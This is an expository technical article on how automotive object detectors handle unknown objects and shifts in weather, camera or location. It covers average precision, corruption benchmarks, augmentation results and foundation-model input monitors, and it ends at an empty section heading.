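# Testing automotive object detectors on shifted inputs and unknown objects, and training them with added unknown objects

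## How a detector with fixed classes responds to unfamiliar inputs

An object detector is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes an image and returns a list of rectangles, each with a class name and a score. Cars with driver assistance or automated driving run one on their camera images, and other software in the car uses its output to predict where road users will go and to decide whether to brake. The developers fix the set of classes before training. BDD100K, a widely used collection of labelled American street scenes, has ten: car, truck, bus, train, motorcycle, bicycle, pedestrian, rider, traffic light and traffic sign.

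Roads also contain objects outside the detector's fixed classes, such as a deer, a mattress that has fallen off a trailer or a wheelie bin in the lane. Even an ordinary car looks different in fog, at night or through another make of camera. Some researchers measure how detectors respond to such inputs. Others change the training data, often by adding artificial or borrowed unknown objects, in the hope that the detector will then handle real ones better. Both kinds of work depend on how a detector produces its boxes.

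### From an image to a list of boxes

The network first turns the pixels into a feature map, a coarse grid in which each cell holds a long list of numbers describing the patch of image around it. From this grid it produces candidate boxes, often thousands for a handful of objects. Faster R-CNN, an older design that much of the research still uses, works in two stages. The first proposes regions that may contain an object of some kind, and the second assigns class scores to each region and corrects its edges. YOLO detectors predict boxes and class scores in a single pass.

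For K classes, Faster R-CNN has K+1 outputs, and the extra one stands for background. The network computes a raw number z for each output, and the softmax function turns these numbers into shares that add up to one:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_0) + exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)), where output 0 is background.

A detector with only two classes, car and pedestrian, might give a candidate box raw values of 1 for background, 3 for car and 0 for pedestrian. Its car score is then about 0.84. This score means only that "car" fits much better than the other two entries. It may still fit badly, because the formula has no entry for an object that is none of these. Other designs, including YOLOv8, score each class separately between 0 and 1, and treat a box as background when every score is low.

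Most candidate boxes never reach the final list, because a confidence threshold removes every box whose score is too low. Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *FindMeIfYouCan*, write the detector as M(x, t*) = {b, c}, which takes an image x and a threshold t* and returns boxes b and class scores c. They set t* to the value that gives the best accuracy on test images with the known classes. This is common practice, and it means that unknown objects do not affect the threshold.

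Several of the surviving boxes usually cover the same car. The standard measure of their overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels, one shifted sideways by 50, share 5,000 pixels and cover 15,000, so their IoU is one third. With a shift of 20 pixels, it is two thirds. The usual procedure for removing duplicates, non-maximum suppression, keeps the box with the highest score, deletes boxes of the same class whose IoU with it exceeds a set threshold, and repeats this with the remaining boxes. Because the deletion often runs separately for each class, one odd object can end up with two boxes, such as "car" and "truck". Detectors of the DETR family don't need this step because their training penalises a second box on the same object.

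### Average precision

Testers grade a detector by comparing its boxes with boxes drawn by people. A predicted box counts as correct if it has the right class and its IoU with a human-drawn box reaches some limit, often 0.5. Each human-drawn box can be matched to only one prediction. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of labelled objects that the detector found. Lowering the confidence threshold keeps more boxes, which tends to raise recall and lower precision, so a single pair of values describes the detector at only one threshold. Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold varies.

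Suppose a test set contains four cars and the detector returns five boxes. Ranked from highest score to lowest, the boxes are correct, correct, wrong, correct and wrong. Precision is 1 at the first two correct boxes and 3/4 at the third, and the detector misses the fourth car. Each car accounts for a quarter of recall, so AP is 0.25 × (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0), or about 0.69. Testers then average AP over the classes, and usually also over several IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which favors detectors whose boxes fit tightly.

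Average precision (AP), the standard measure, counts only labelled objects of known classes. If a deer stands in a test image and the detector produces no box for it, AP does not change. If the detector puts a "pedestrian" box on the deer, the box is wrong and precision falls, so producing no box gives the better score.

### Why an untrained object may get no box

Training also makes the detector more likely to classify unlisted objects as background. At each step, the training program compares the candidate boxes with the labelled ones. A common rule gives a candidate the class of a labelled object if their IoU is at least 0.5, and the target "background" otherwise. Suppose a training image shows a wheelie bin at the kerb. Nobody has drawn a box around it, because "bin" is not on the list of classes. Every candidate that fits the bin therefore becomes an example of background, just like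 a candidate on bare asphalt. The usual penalty for such a candidate is −log p_0, which is about 1.6 when the background share p_0 is 0.2 and about 0.1 when it is 0.9. Reducing this penalty shifts the network's weights towards classifying bins as background.

Montoya and colleagues, citing earlier work by Dhamija and others, state that training teaches a detector to locate the listed classes and to ignore all other objects along with the background. This also applies to the proposal stage of Faster R-CNN. That stage needs no class names and could in principle propose a region around anything that looks like an object, but its training uses the same labels and penalizes it for proposing the unlabelled bin.

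The argument is strongest for objects that appeared unlabelled in the training images. Training sets no target for objects that never appeared, so the detector's response depends on what their features resemble. A horse-drawn carriage, for example, has wheels and a body and may well score as a car.

Because the labels cause so much of the problem, changing the training data is an obvious remedy. Data augmentation creates extra training examples from existing material, for instance by mirroring or darkening an image or pasting something into it, with labels to match. The kind that matters most for unknown objects adds objects from outside the class list, along with a training signal that separates them from both the known classes and empty road.

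### Covariate shift and semantic shift

Data are in-distribution (ID) if they come from the same kinds of scenes and classes as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if they differ in appearance, object class or both. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, formalize this with a joint distribution P(X, Y) over inputs X and labels Y. Covariate shift changes P(X), the look of the inputs, but not the set of possible labels. Semantic shift changes P(Y), typically because new classes occur, and also changes P(X) because the inputs now include images of those classes.

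A covariate shift changes how a scene looks but not the classes of object in it. Examples are thick fog on a street that the detector knows from sunny afternoons, a different camera, or a move from California to a city where the taxis and road signs look different. The detector should still find the cars in these scenes. A semantic shift introduces an object that doesn't fit any of the detector's classes, such as a deer on that same street on a sunny afternoon. A deer in fog involves both kinds of shift.

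Yang and colleagues write that under covariate shift, researchers mostly test whether a model still gives the right answer, while under semantic shift the model should not give any of its usual answers. The second requirement is simple for a classifier, which gives one label to a whole image. But in a street scene the deer appears with six ordinary cars, and a detector that withheld everything would be useless, so it has to separate known from unknown objects box by box.

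Whether an object counts as unknown depends on the detector's list of classes. A trailer is an unknown object for a detector whose developers left trailers unlabelled, but a known one if they labelled trailers as trucks.

### Three kinds of error

On the road, a detector can miss an object, label an unknown object as a known class, or draw a box where nothing relevant stands.

Montoya and colleagues measured how often detectors produce no box at all on an existing benchmark of general photographs that are supposed to contain none of the trained classes. A Faster R-CNN trained on BDD100K produced no box above the threshold in 59% of the pictures from Open Images and 45% of those from COCO. When it was trained on Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs with twenty classes, the shares were 27% and 36%. A variant also trained on synthetic outliers, which are artificial examples of something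 unknown, did only a little better. With BDD100K, it produced no box above the threshold in 54% of the Open Images pictures and 40% of the COCO pictures.

These figures do not estimate how often a car would miss an object in its lane. The photographs were an unfamiliar kind of picture for the driving detector and also contained unfamiliar objects, so the figures combine the effects of both shifts. The threshold also accounts for some of the pictures without predictions, and a lower one would have kept more boxes, both correct and incorrect. However, counting pictures leaves out some missed objects, because a picture with one box and five unboxed objects still counts as a picture with a prediction.

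Whether a detector misses an unknown object or misclassifies it seems to depend a good deal on how closely the object resembles the trained classes. In tests by Montoya and colleagues, unknown objects that resembled those classes were easier to locate than dissimilar ones but were more often mistaken for one of the classes. For a car, misclassification can be the less serious error. A box marked "pedestrian" around a bin at least gives the planning software something to avoid, though the software may also predict that the bin will move like a pedestrian.

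The opposite problem arises when the detector draws a box where there is no relevant object. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022), an international standard for hazards that arise although no component has failed, gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway. Testers can distinguish this error from a misnamed unknown object only if someone has labelled the unknown objects. For example, if nobody has drawn a box around a deer, a "pedestrian" box on the deer and one on empty asphalt look the same in the results.

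A crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 shows how wrong and unstable class labels can cause errors later in a driving system. An Uber test car under automated control struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and classified her as a vehicle. It then switched several times between vehicle, "other" and bicycle, and never classified her as a pedestrian. With each switch it discarded her earlier positions, so until 1.2 seconds before impact it predicted that she would stay where she was or move along the neighbouring lane. The case differs from a camera detector meeting an untrained class, because pedestrian was one of the system's classes and the recorded labels came from radar and lidar. But it shows that a label such as "other"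 helps little if the rest of the software doesn't use it well, since this system treated "other" objects as static. The NTSB also found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to react.

ISO 21448 also has a separate clause for dangerous situations that nobody has thought of in advance. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), this clause requires test results to show that the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets acceptance criteria that the developer has defined. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) adds that the standard calls for statistics-based testing to prove this, whereas developers must evaluate the risk of known scenarios explicitly.

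### What the tests ask

Researchers put three different questions to a detector, and a good answer to one is no guarantee of a good answer to another.

One test measures how much accuracy the detector loses on its known classes when the scene changes. The tester computes AP on clear images and on foggy ones and compares the two. This needs labels only for the known classes, so it gives no information about how the detector responds to other objects, such as deer.

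Another question is whether a method can flag a box, or a whole image, as unfamiliar. The method gives each item an out-of-distribution (OOD) score, a number for how well the item fits the training data. Measures such as AUROC and FPR95 summarise how well the scores separate familiar items from unfamiliar ones. What counts as success under covariate shift depends on the developer's purpose. A developer who wants the car to keep driving through fog wants a detector that fog does not affect, while one who wants the car to hand over to the driver wants an alarm, possibly on the same image.

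Testing whether the system finds unknown objects requires human-drawn boxes around them. The basic measure is unknown recall, the share of these objects that the system locates and marks as unknown.

Flagging unknown objects is easy to confuse with finding them, and Montoya and colleagues argue that the field's usual benchmark makes this confusion more likely. Suppose a test route has 100 unknown objects. The detector produces boxes for 40 of them, and the scoring method separates all 40 perfectly from the boxes on real cars and pedestrians. The result is perfect when measured on boxes, but unknown recall is at most 40% because the other 60 objects had no box to score.

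## Measuring accuracy loss when weather, cameras or places change

The simplest test of covariate shift compares a detector's AP in its training conditions, such as clear days, with its AP on the same classes in other conditions, such as night. Researchers usually report AP multiplied by 100, so the 0.69 in the earlier example would appear as 69.

The drop in accuracy is easy to calculate, but its cause is often unclear, because pictures from another night, city or car usually differ from the training pictures in several ways at once. Some testers avoid this problem by altering existing images and keeping everything else fixed. Others use real photographs of bad weather or distant cities and accept that several changes are mixed together.

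### Simulated corruptions

The most tightly controlled way to measure this loss is to corrupt the images in an existing test set with software and keep the original human-drawn boxes. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues did this to three datasets in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019), including Cityscapes, a collection of mostly German street scenes. They adapted 15 corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich had designed for testing image classifiers. Three add noise, four blur the image, four imitate weather or light (snow, frost, fog and extra brightness), and four make other changes, such as heavy JPEG compression. Each has five strengths, so one photograph yields 75 corrupted copies. The benchmark's rules forbid training on any of the 15 corruptions, because the aim is to measure how well a detector detects objects under corruptions it has not seen before.

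Mean performance under corruption (mPC) averages AP over the strengths and then over the corruptions:

mPC = (1/N_c) × Σ_c [ (1/N_s) × Σ_s P_(c,s) ]

Here P_(c,s) is the AP under corruption c at strength s, N_c is 15 and N_s is 5. Relative performance under corruption (rPC) divides the result by the AP on undamaged images:

rPC = mPC / P_clean

Suppose a detector has a clean AP of 40 and is tested on two corruptions, each at two strengths. Its AP is 30 and 20 in fog, an average of 25, and 24 and 6 under noise, an average of 15. Its mPC is therefore 20 and its rPC is 50%. Suppose a second detector has a clean AP of 30 and an mPC of 18, so its rPC is 60%. The second detector loses a smaller share of its accuracy, but the first is still more accurate on corrupted images. Michaelis and colleagues rank detectors by mPC and ask for clean AP, mPC and rPC to be reported.

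In the 2019 results from Michaelis and colleagues, a Faster R-CNN on Cityscapes fell from 36.4 on clean images to 12.2 on corrupted ones, an rPC of 33%. The same design had an rPC of 50% on COCO and 60% on Pascal VOC, and they note that Cityscapes contains many small objects. How much a corruption changed the image poorly predicted how much accuracy fell. Fog and brightness alter nearly every pixel but leave edges and shapes in place, while impulse noise alters only a few scattered pixels and reduces accuracy far more.

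These averages depend on which corruptions are included. Seven of the 15 are types of noise or blur, and each counts as much as fog or snow, although frosted-glass blur will rarely affect a car's camera. A single mPC therefore doesn't estimate the accuracy loss on any particular road. Lidar-based detectors have their own corruption tests.

### Real fog, rain, snow and night

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors to find cars, buses, trucks and people in 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K. They then tested the detectors, without further training, on ACDC, a collection of European street scenes in real fog, rain, snow and darkness. The table gives each detector's AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5, the percentage of AP it lost, and the average share it kept over the four conditions.

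| Detector | Clear AP | Lost in fog | Lost in rain | Lost in snow | Lost at night | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 60.2 | 0% | 29% | 24% | 58% | 73% |
| YOLOv8m | 67.0 | 0.2% | 25% | 23% | 53% | 75% |
| YOLO11m | 68.2 | 0% | 24% | 24% | 54% | 75% |
| Faster R-CNN | 55.9 | 0% | 19% | 16% | 50% | 80% |
| DETR | 28.0 | 3% | 35% | 24% | 63% | 69% |

The last column, which Mahin and colleagues call the Weather Robustness Index, is the same kind of ratio as rPC and has the same weakness. Faster R-CNN ranks as the most robust, but its average AP in bad conditions is 45.0, below YOLO11m's 50.9. DETR's low ratio is weak evidence about its design, because its AP of 28 on clear days suggests that its training went badly.

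Every detector loses about half its AP or more at night, but the loss varies widely between classes. For YOLO11m, it is 22% for cars, 35% for people, 78% for buses and 91% for trucks. The average gives each class the same weight, although the night images contain 2,000 cars and only 22 trucks. If classes were weighted by their number of objects in the night images, the overall loss would be about 26% instead of 54%. Neither weighting is wrong, since a missed truck matters however rare trucks are, but 22 trucks are too few for a reliable figure. All three YOLO models have a truck recall of 0.2273 at night, which is five trucks out of 22.

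Michaelis and colleagues compared day and night within BDD100K in 2019. Their Faster R-CNN, trained on daytime images, scored 30.0 by day and 21.5 at night, a loss of 28%. Rain barely lowered the score (from 27.8 to 27.6), while snow lowered it by 15%. They warn that images labelled "rainy" in BDD100K often show a wet road but no falling rain. Their classes and overlap thresholds differ from those of Mahin and colleagues, so the two losses at night are not directly comparable. Still, the loss was 28% within one dataset and 50% or more across two, so something besides darkness probably contributed to the larger figure.

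AP also averages over all confidence thresholds, whereas a car runs its detector at one. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) tested a YOLOv8x trained on COCO at a fixed threshold, chosen so that the detector would miss at most 20% of the objects in an image on average on clear days in BDD100K. At the same threshold it missed 28% to 36% at night. Lowering the threshold separately for each night condition brought the misses back to 20% but produced 43 to 117 false boxes per image, too many for any planning software to brake for. To use separate thresholds, the car would also need a monitor that recognises which condition it is in, and the camera-based weather estimators that Taylor and colleagues tried could not reliably identify fog.

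### Another place or another camera

Tests across cities and countries usually train a detector on one driving dataset and test it on another. Taylor and colleagues summarise a test in which Oksuz and others trained a variant of Faster R-CNN on nuImages, which comes from Boston and Singapore, and tested it on BDD45K, built from BDD100K. At its chosen threshold, the detector missed 58% of the labelled objects, while only 13% of its boxes were false. The IoU limit was just 0.1, so even badly placed boxes could count as detections, and most of the errors were objects with no usable box. BDD45K also contains several kinds of weather, and without the miss rate on nuImages, the test can't show how many of the misses were due to the change of dataset.

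Detectors lose much more accuracy when moved between some datasets than between others. In *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity*, Chakraborty, Mitra and colleagues (2026) sorted datasets into those with varied everyday scenes and those tied to one narrow environment, then tested a standard family of detectors on every pair of training and test sets. Accuracy held up fairly well between datasets of the same type and dropped substantially between types. By that pattern, a detector trained on one city's streets should lose less accuracy on another city's streets than on holiday photographs.

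A new camera, or the same camera on another car, changes the geometry of the image. When the camera is mounted higher, the point where the tyres of the car ahead touch the road appears lower in the image. A network that has learned to estimate distance from the position of that point will then underestimate the distance. This matters most for detectors that estimate each object's position in metres from a single camera. *Generalizing Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2025) identifies errors in estimated distance as the main reason such detectors lose accuracy at new camera heights. It compares distances that the network predicts directly with distances derived from the ground plane. Changing the camera height shifts their errors in opposite directions, so averaging the two estimates cancels part of the error.

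The effect of a camera's mounting position is hard to isolate on real roads, because two cars rarely record the same scene at the same moment from the same spot. *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection* (2025) therefore uses a driving simulator. Its CamShift dataset shows every scene twice, through six cameras placed as on an SUV and through six placed as on a subcompact. Lenses, traffic and labels are identical, so any difference in accuracy comes from the viewpoint. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) used real vehicles, where camera height, tilt and field of view all differed at once. For one of its detectors, it re-rendered each image as if the camera model from that detector's training data had taken it. Both papers concern detectors that place objects in 3D space. A 2D detector does not have to estimate distance, so a change in camera height may reduce its accuracy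 less.

### What else changes with the dataset

Mahin and colleagues keep bad weather out of the training data, but their design doesn't isolate the effect of the environment, although they write that it does. The clear images come from American roads and the test images from European ones, with different cameras and different people drawing the boxes. The fog results show that more than the weather changed. AP for buses rose in fog for all five detectors, from 53.7 to 65.6 for YOLOv8n. The foggy images contain only 23 buses, and those were probably easier to detect. The formula for the loss also replaces any gain with zero, so the improvement doesn't appear in the table of losses.

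Class frequencies affect AP even if the detector treats each object as before. The clear test images have about 62 trucks per 100 images, the foggy ones 82, and the night ones between four and five. Suppose a detector finds half of the trucks and adds ten false truck boxes per 100 images. With 60 trucks per 100 images, 30 of its 40 truck boxes are right, a precision of 75%. With four trucks, two of its 12 boxes are right, and precision falls to 17%.

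The truck figures for YOLO11m follow this pattern. Its precision was 67% on clear days, 83% in fog and 13% at night, while its recall was 59%, 49% and 23%. The lower recall at night indicates a real loss, but the rarity of trucks exaggerates that loss in the AP. In fog, the AP may instead have hidden a loss. It rose slightly, from 63.4 on clear days to 65.9, although the detector found a smaller share of the trucks at the reported operating points.

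A wider lens also makes every car smaller in pixels, and small objects are harder to detect in any weather. Differences in labelling rules can lower a detector's score even when it has made no error. For example, annotators may draw a box around the whole of a half-hidden car in one dataset, but only around the visible half in another. The two boxes have an IoU of 0.5, so a detector that has learned the first rule perfectly will barely pass on the second dataset at a threshold of 0.5 and fail at any stricter one.

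Testers can reduce these problems by comparing conditions within one dataset, as Michaelis and colleagues did with day and night, or by adding clear-weather images of the same streets. Even then, a loss may have two causes. The images may be unfamiliar, which better training can fix, or they may contain less information, as when fog completely hides a distant car. A second detector trained on labelled images of the new condition, often called an oracle, helps to separate these causes. Taylor and colleagues report an oracle score for DA-Detect, a 2023 method that adapts a detector to synthetic fog. On street scenes with added fog, the detector scored 23.4 before adaptation and 42.3 after it, and the oracle scored 45.6. The oracle scored about 22 points higher than the unadapted detector on the same images, so at least that much of the loss came from unfamiliarity.

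### Whether simulated corruptions predict real losses

Simulated corruptions avoid most of these confounds, since the streets, objects and labels stay the same. Their value for driving depends on whether a detector that does well on them also does well in real weather. The fullest evidence comes from segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel instead of drawing boxes. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) scored many such models, all trained on Cityscapes, on both the 15 corruptions at medium strength and the real bad weather in ACDC.

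Across the models, the average score under simulated corruption and the score on ACDC had a correlation of 0.759, where 1 would mean that all models lie on a straight line. For single conditions, the correlation between simulated and real versions was 0.867 for snow and 0.349 for fog, and changed brightness had a correlation of 0.270 with real night. Squaring these values shows that a straight line accounts for about 75% of the differences between models for snow, 12% for fog and 7% for night. Agnihotri and colleagues go too far in concluding from the overall figure that researchers need not photograph real conditions, because the agreement is weakest for night, the condition in which the detectors of Mahin and colleagues lost the most accuracy. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) contains the same comparison within a larger benchmark, again with weak agreement for fog and brightness.

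The way fog is simulated may be part of the problem. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, but the fog among the 15 corruptions is a patterned haze that doesn't depend on distance. Simulated frost, which lays a half-transparent picture of ice over the scene, predicted performance in real fog better (0.680) than simulated fog did.

Such a correlation also does not show how large the loss is. A simulation could rank all the models correctly and still predict only half the accuracy loss that real snow causes. Some correlation would appear even if the simulation captured nothing specific to weather, because a generally better model tends to score higher on any set of street scenes. Tests of robustness therefore have to account for each model's score on clean images.

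### Effective robustness, COCO-O and COUNTS

In 2023, Mao, Chen and colleagues, in *COCO-O*, applied a measure that does this, effective robustness. They plotted the clean and shifted AP of 11 classic detectors and fitted a straight line with a slope of 0.45. The effective robustness of a detector f is its distance above or below that line:

ER(f) = AP_shifted(f) − 0.45 × AP_clean(f)

A Faster R-CNN with a standard backbone, the part of the network that computes the feature map, has a clean AP of 37.4. The line predicts a shifted AP of 16.8, and the detector scores 16.4. With a newer backbone, PVTv2-B2, the clean AP rises to 45.6 and the shifted AP to 24.9. The line predicts 20.5, so the effective robustness is a little over 4 points. Of the 8.5 points gained on shifted images, about 3.7 come from the better clean score, and the rest comes from greater robustness. An effective robustness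 of zero does not show that a detector is safe, because a detector exactly on the line still loses 55% of its AP.

COCO-O contains 6,782 images found through internet searches, with 26,624 labelled boxes covering the 80 COCO classes. The images fall into six groups: bad weather, paintings, handmade objects such as toys, cartoons, tattoos and sketches. The standard Faster R-CNN scored 25.1 on the weather group and 9.8 on sketches. Mao and colleagues tested more than 100 detectors and found that the choice of backbone affected robustness much more than the later parts of the network did. DETR did worse on the shifted images than its clean AP would predict, with an AP of 42.0 on clean images and 17.1 on shifted ones. The best results came from very large models trained on huge collections of extra images. Mao and colleagues caution that those collections may have included cartoons and paintings,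 so these models may already have been familiar with the kinds of images in the test.

*COUNTS* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger collection of more than 222,000 natural images, with about 1.2 million boxes and 14 kinds of shift, including snow, rain and dim light. COCO-O is only a test set, but COUNTS is large enough for training as well, so testers can train a detector on some kinds of scene and test it on others. This lets them control what the detector has seen, at least in that stage of training. Li and colleagues found that larger models and more pre-training raised accuracy considerably on familiar kinds of images but left marked weaknesses on unfamiliar ones. They also tested how well general AI models that take both images and text could match words to image regions. GPT-4o reached 56.7% and Gemini 1.5 reached 28.0%, though both models are now old.

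COCO-O and COUNTS consist of general images, and most of their shifts never occur on a road. A detector's failure on tattoos of dogs is some evidence of how it recognises objects but very little evidence of its recall in fog. COCO-O's weather group is the closest to driving conditions, with 961 images across all 80 classes.

### What ordinary augmentation recovers

Data augmentation can make a detector less sensitive to such changes without new labels. Michaelis and colleagues used style transfer, which keeps the layout of a photograph but replaces its surface textures with those of a painting. A stylised car is still car-shaped but may have the brushwork of an oil painting, so the detector has to rely more on shape. They added one stylised copy of each training image to the original set and kept the same bounding boxes. The table compares a Faster R-CNN trained on the originals alone with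 one trained on the combined set.

| Test images | Originals only | With stylised copies |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, undamaged | 36.4 | 36.3 |
| Cityscapes, 15 corruptions | 12.2 | 17.2 |
| Cityscapes, densest simulated fog | 18.7 | 26.2 |
| BDD100K, real rain | 27.6 | 28.0 |
| BDD100K, real snow | 23.6 | 24.2 |
| BDD100K, real night | 21.5 | 22.5 |

None of the tested conditions appeared in the training data, so the gain carries over to corruptions the detector was not trained on. However, the gain is one point or less on real images, compared with five to seven and a half points on simulated ones. Rain had lowered accuracy only slightly, so there was little to recover, but at night the detector had lost 8.5 points and regained one. Adding stylised copies can also lower accuracy on undamaged images, as on COCO, where AP fell from 36.3 to 34.6. Replacing the originals with stylised copies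 was worse. On Cityscapes, it gave an mPC of 14.7, below the 17.2 of the mixed training set. Its rPC of 52% was the highest of the three training schemes, but only because the clean AP had dropped to 28.5.

Mao and colleagues found a larger gain on COCO-O, where stylised training raised a Faster R-CNN's AP on shifted images from 16.4 to 20.4. Part of this gain may not carry over to other kinds of shift, because the training textures came from paintings and COCO-O's test images include paintings, cartoons and sketches.

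Another approach is to add simulated weather to the training images directly. The usual model of fog computes the colour of each pixel from the distance d to the object behind it:

I = J × t + A × (1 − t), with t = exp(−β × d)

J is the colour on a clear day, A is the colour of the fog, and β sets the fog's density. In the densest fog in the table above, β is 0.02 per metre. A car 50 metres away then keeps exp(−1), or about 37%, of its original colour, and the rest comes from the fog. At 100 metres, it keeps about 14%. The model assumes uniform fog in daylight and doesn't reproduce headlights glowing in mist or water on the lens.

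Training with such images helps somewhat in real fog. Taylor and colleagues list a result by Sakaridis and others, in which further training on synthetic fog raised a detector's AP for cars from 30.5 to 35.3, though the test used only 33 real foggy photographs. Liu and others tested on a larger set of real hazy images, where a YOLOv3 scored 28.8 with ordinary training and 30.8 when trained on the data used for their own method. The full method, which also learns to filter each image before detection, scored 37.1.

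Training on simulated weather also helps with fewer kinds of image corruption than style transfer does. Michaelis and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Geirhos and others in which image classifiers trained on one type of corruption did not improve on other types. A developer who adds synthetic fog to the training images can therefore expect some improvement in fog, but not necessarily at night.

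An augmentation's resemblance to the expected shift does not reliably predict whether it will help. Mao and colleagues removed the augmentations of a YOLOX-S detector one at a time and retested it on COCO-O. Removing random changes of colour and brightness, which look most like a change of light, lowered AP by only 0.3 points. Removing MixUp, which blends two training images into one that no camera would normally record, lowered AP from 19.8 to 17.7.

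## Recognising an unfamiliar scene from the whole image

Augmentation recovers only part of the accuracy a detector loses in fog or at night. Some developers therefore add a monitor, a second program that raises an alarm when a camera image differs too much from the training images. The monitor gives the whole image a single OOD score, however many objects it contains. After an alarm, the car might slow down, pull over or ask the driver to take control.

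### From training images to an alarm

Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, tested monitors that need no access to the internals of the network they protect. Each uses a vision foundation model, a large network already trained on a huge and varied collection of images. The most successful monitor uses the image encoder of Grounding DINO, a detector that looks for objects named in a text prompt. This encoder turns an image into a feature vector f, a list of 768 numbers. Similar scenes usually get similar vectors, even if their pixels differ. Keser and colleagues ran the Cityscapes training images through the encoder without changing its weights.

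The monitor then needs a description of which vectors are normal. The simplest method averages the training vectors and measures how close a new vector's direction is to that of the average. This can fail when the training images form several groups. Suppose the encoder returned one number instead of 768. Half of the training images show city centres and have values around 2, while the other half show suburbs and have values around 8, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The average is 5, so a new image with the value 5 would seem as typical as possible, although hardly any training image has a value near 5.

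A Gaussian mixture model avoids this mistake by placing a bell curve over each group and adding the curves together:

p(f) = π_1 N(f; μ_1, Σ_1) + … + π_K N(f; μ_K, Σ_K)

N is a bell curve with centre μ and spread Σ, and π is its weight. In the example, the density p is about 0.20 at the value 2 and 0.004 at 5, which is 45 times lower. With 768 features, each additional curve adds almost 300,000 parameters. Keser and colleagues chose the number of curves with the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters.

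The best results came from another density model, a normalising flow. This is a reversible neural network g that learns to warp the training vectors until they form one standard bell curve, whose density is easy to calculate:

p(f) = N(g(f); 0, I) × |det J(f)|

J(f) is the matrix of derivatives of g, and its determinant corrects for the warping. In the one-number example, if g doubles distances near some point, the density there is twice the value of the bell curve. To keep g reversible, each layer leaves half of the numbers unchanged and uses them to calculate how to scale and shift the other half.

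While the car is driving, the monitor encodes the current image, calculates log p(f) and raises an alarm if the result is below a threshold. Fitting the density requires no unfamiliar images, although Keser and colleagues describe using a few to set the threshold.

The benchmark's main measure, FPR95, is the share of unfamiliar images that a monitor accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. At that threshold, a monitor with an FPR95 of 16% flags 84 of every 100 unfamiliar images, but also five of every 100 familiar ones. At ten familiar images a second, it would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average. A car would have to combine several images before reacting, or use a more permissive threshold and miss more unfamiliar images.

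### Results on obstacles, fog and rain

Keser and colleagues compared 19 versions of four encoders (CLIP, DINO, DINOv2 and Grounding DINO), each with five ways of describing the training vectors. In most tests, the familiar images came from the Cityscapes validation set. They tested semantic shift on Lost and Found, which shows real hazards such as lost cargo on German streets, and on Cityscapes images with objects added by a generative model. They tested covariate shift on images with simulated fog, rain and lens flare, and on images of real bad weather from ACDC.

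They also ran seven existing OOD scores on a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes. The table includes three of these: Energy, which combines the network's raw outputs; KNN, which measures the distance to the nearest training features; and GradNorm, which uses the size of the network's gradients. In another comparison, they replaced the foundation models with encoders of the same design trained only on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The table gives FPR95, so lower values are better.

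| Monitor | Real obstacles | Painted-in objects | Dense simulated fog | Simulated rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 97% | 97% | 99% | 99% |
| KNN | 78% | 91% | 88% | 94% |
| GradNorm | 43% | 94% | 6% | 0% |
| ImageNet Swin-B, flow | 44% | 53% | 35% | 5% |
| CLIP ResNet-50, mixture | 36% | 66% | 47% | 43% |
| Grounding DINO Swin-B, flow | 16% | 2% | 0% | 2% |

A monitor that guessed at random would have an FPR95 of 95%, so Energy did no better than chance. Grounding DINO with a normalising flow did much better than the same Swin-B design trained on ImageNet, which suggests that its broader training helped. The results for CLIP's ResNet-50 were mixed. It did better than its ImageNet counterpart on both kinds of object, but with a mixture model it accepted 47% of the foggy images, compared with 28% for the counterpart.

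The density model mattered at least as much as the encoder. On the painted-in objects, Grounding DINO had an FPR95 of 83% with average similarity, 58% with a Gaussian mixture and 2% with a flow. The best result is the best of 95 combinations, but a developer would have to choose one before knowing how it performs on new kinds of image. Grounding DINO with a flow did well on most of the test sets, so luck is unlikely to explain its whole lead.

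The AUROC can make a monitor look better than it would be in use. It is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar image is scored as more familiar than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. On the painted-in objects, a large CLIP encoder with a mixture model had an AUROC of 0.94, yet at the 95% threshold it accepted 53% of the altered images.

The low figures for obstacles also don't prove that the monitors responded to the obstacles. Lost and Found comes from different recordings than Cityscapes. Keser and colleagues chose it for its similar surroundings, but a monitor could still tell the two datasets apart by the type of street or small differences in the camera image. The generative model may also have left traces that a monitor could detect in the images with painted-in objects. Testers could check both explanations by scoring images of the same Lost and Found streets without obstacles,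 and Cityscapes images in which the generator had repainted an ordinary patch of road.

Speed is a smaller problem. On a powerful graphics processor, the larger Grounding DINO encoder handled about 16 full-size images a second and the smallest CLIP encoder about 64. Keser and colleagues suggest checking only every few frames or shrinking the images.

### Other monitors and ageing cameras

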